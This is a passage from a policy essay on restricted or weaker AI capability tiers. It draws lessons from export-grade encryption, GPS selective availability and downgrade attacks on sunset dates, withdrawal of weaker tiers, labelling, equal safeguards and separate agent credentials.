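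A restriction with an end date may lapse while the danger remains. Officials can avoid this by renewing it, but they may then renew it out of habit. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes a 72-hour emergency review that could lead to a temporary order. The order would lapse unless, within 30 days, a new agency issued a written decision based on independently validated evidence. The computing limits in the AI Diffusion Rule would have risen on a fixed schedule, but the government never enforced them.

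Ending a rule doesn't remove the products made to comply with it. The encryption rule of 2000 let companies export stronger products but didn't require them to withdraw the weak ones. Requiring companies to remove the weaker AI tier when its mandate ends would fill this gap. In 1995, the National Research Council similarly recommended that the government immediately stop adding errors to civilian GPS signals and, after three years, permanently disable the feature that produced them. The government took five years to stop adding the errors and another seven to decide to leave the feature out of new satellites.

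Removing a model harms anyone who still depends on it. In June 2026, Legion LegalTech told a court that losing access to Anthropic's models was making its business less viable. Researchers also can't repeat earlier studies on a retired model. Notice periods reduce this harm, but they also keep the weaker tier in use for longer.

No AI rule described so far includes such a duty, though some providers have useful practices. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* says that new customers can't use a model due for retirement, and that existing customers may lose access after 15 days without using it. A similar practice would have removed export-grade ciphers from most servers years earlier, because hardly anyone was using them. A legal duty would have to cover cloud companies as well as developers, or a model could remain available from one company after another had removed it. Nobody could comply with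 the duty for open-weight models.

### Labels, safeguards and credentials

Owners of TEA1 radios could not protect themselves against a weakness they didn't know about. With visible labels, users would know which model they have, how it is restricted and when the restriction ends. So many people could correct the errors in GPS because those errors were public knowledge. For a government, the drawback is that a label helps people get around the restriction and may show attackers which customers have weaker tools.

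Providers have partly adopted labelling. Anthropic now tells Fable 5 users when a weaker model answers, and business customers can download a record of which models they used. OpenAI publishes shutdown dates in a form that software can check. But these measures inform the company that buys access, and the information may not reach the people who use its products. Chicago Policy Review argues that allied governments should know what determines the level of capability they receive and when the United States may restrict it, but no agreement yet guarantees this.

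A 40-bit key was weak protection by design, so foreign users given the weaker tier were necessarily less secure. An AI provider could, at least in principle, withhold hacking ability from some customers and still give all of them the same defences against hidden instructions. The safeguards that protect users would then be equal, but the filters against misuse would still differ, since they are often what makes one tier weaker than another.

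The main burden of a weaker tier is that the provider must keep testing and maintaining models it would rather drop. Anthropic classes models that no longer receive updates as "legacy", and restricted customers would be poorly served if they were left on them. In Anthropic's own tests, safeguards made its weaker models nearly as hard to trick as its strongest when browsing the web, but not when writing code. No rule requires the weaker models to be equally well protected in either task.

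The last measure is to share no credentials between tiers. Shared keys let attackers use A5/2 against calls encrypted with A5/1, and SSLv2 against modern web connections. GPS did not have this weakness because its military signal had its own encryption, with keys the military distributed by hand.

AI agents often hold passwords or access keys for a company's files and accounts. If a task moves from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 halfway through, the weaker model presumably inherits that access. A company could instead set up separate credentials for each model, with less access for the weaker one. It would then have to manage more keys, and a long task might stop at every switch to the weaker model until someone approved the change.

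OpenAI took a small step in this direction in August 2026, when, according to its *Changelog*, it gave the two Daybreak levels separate model names. A customer's software can now identify which level it is requesting, but the same key can still give access to more than one tier. In September, OpenAI also let administrators set a maximum lifetime for new access keys. This limits how long a forgotten key keeps working, but it is optional.
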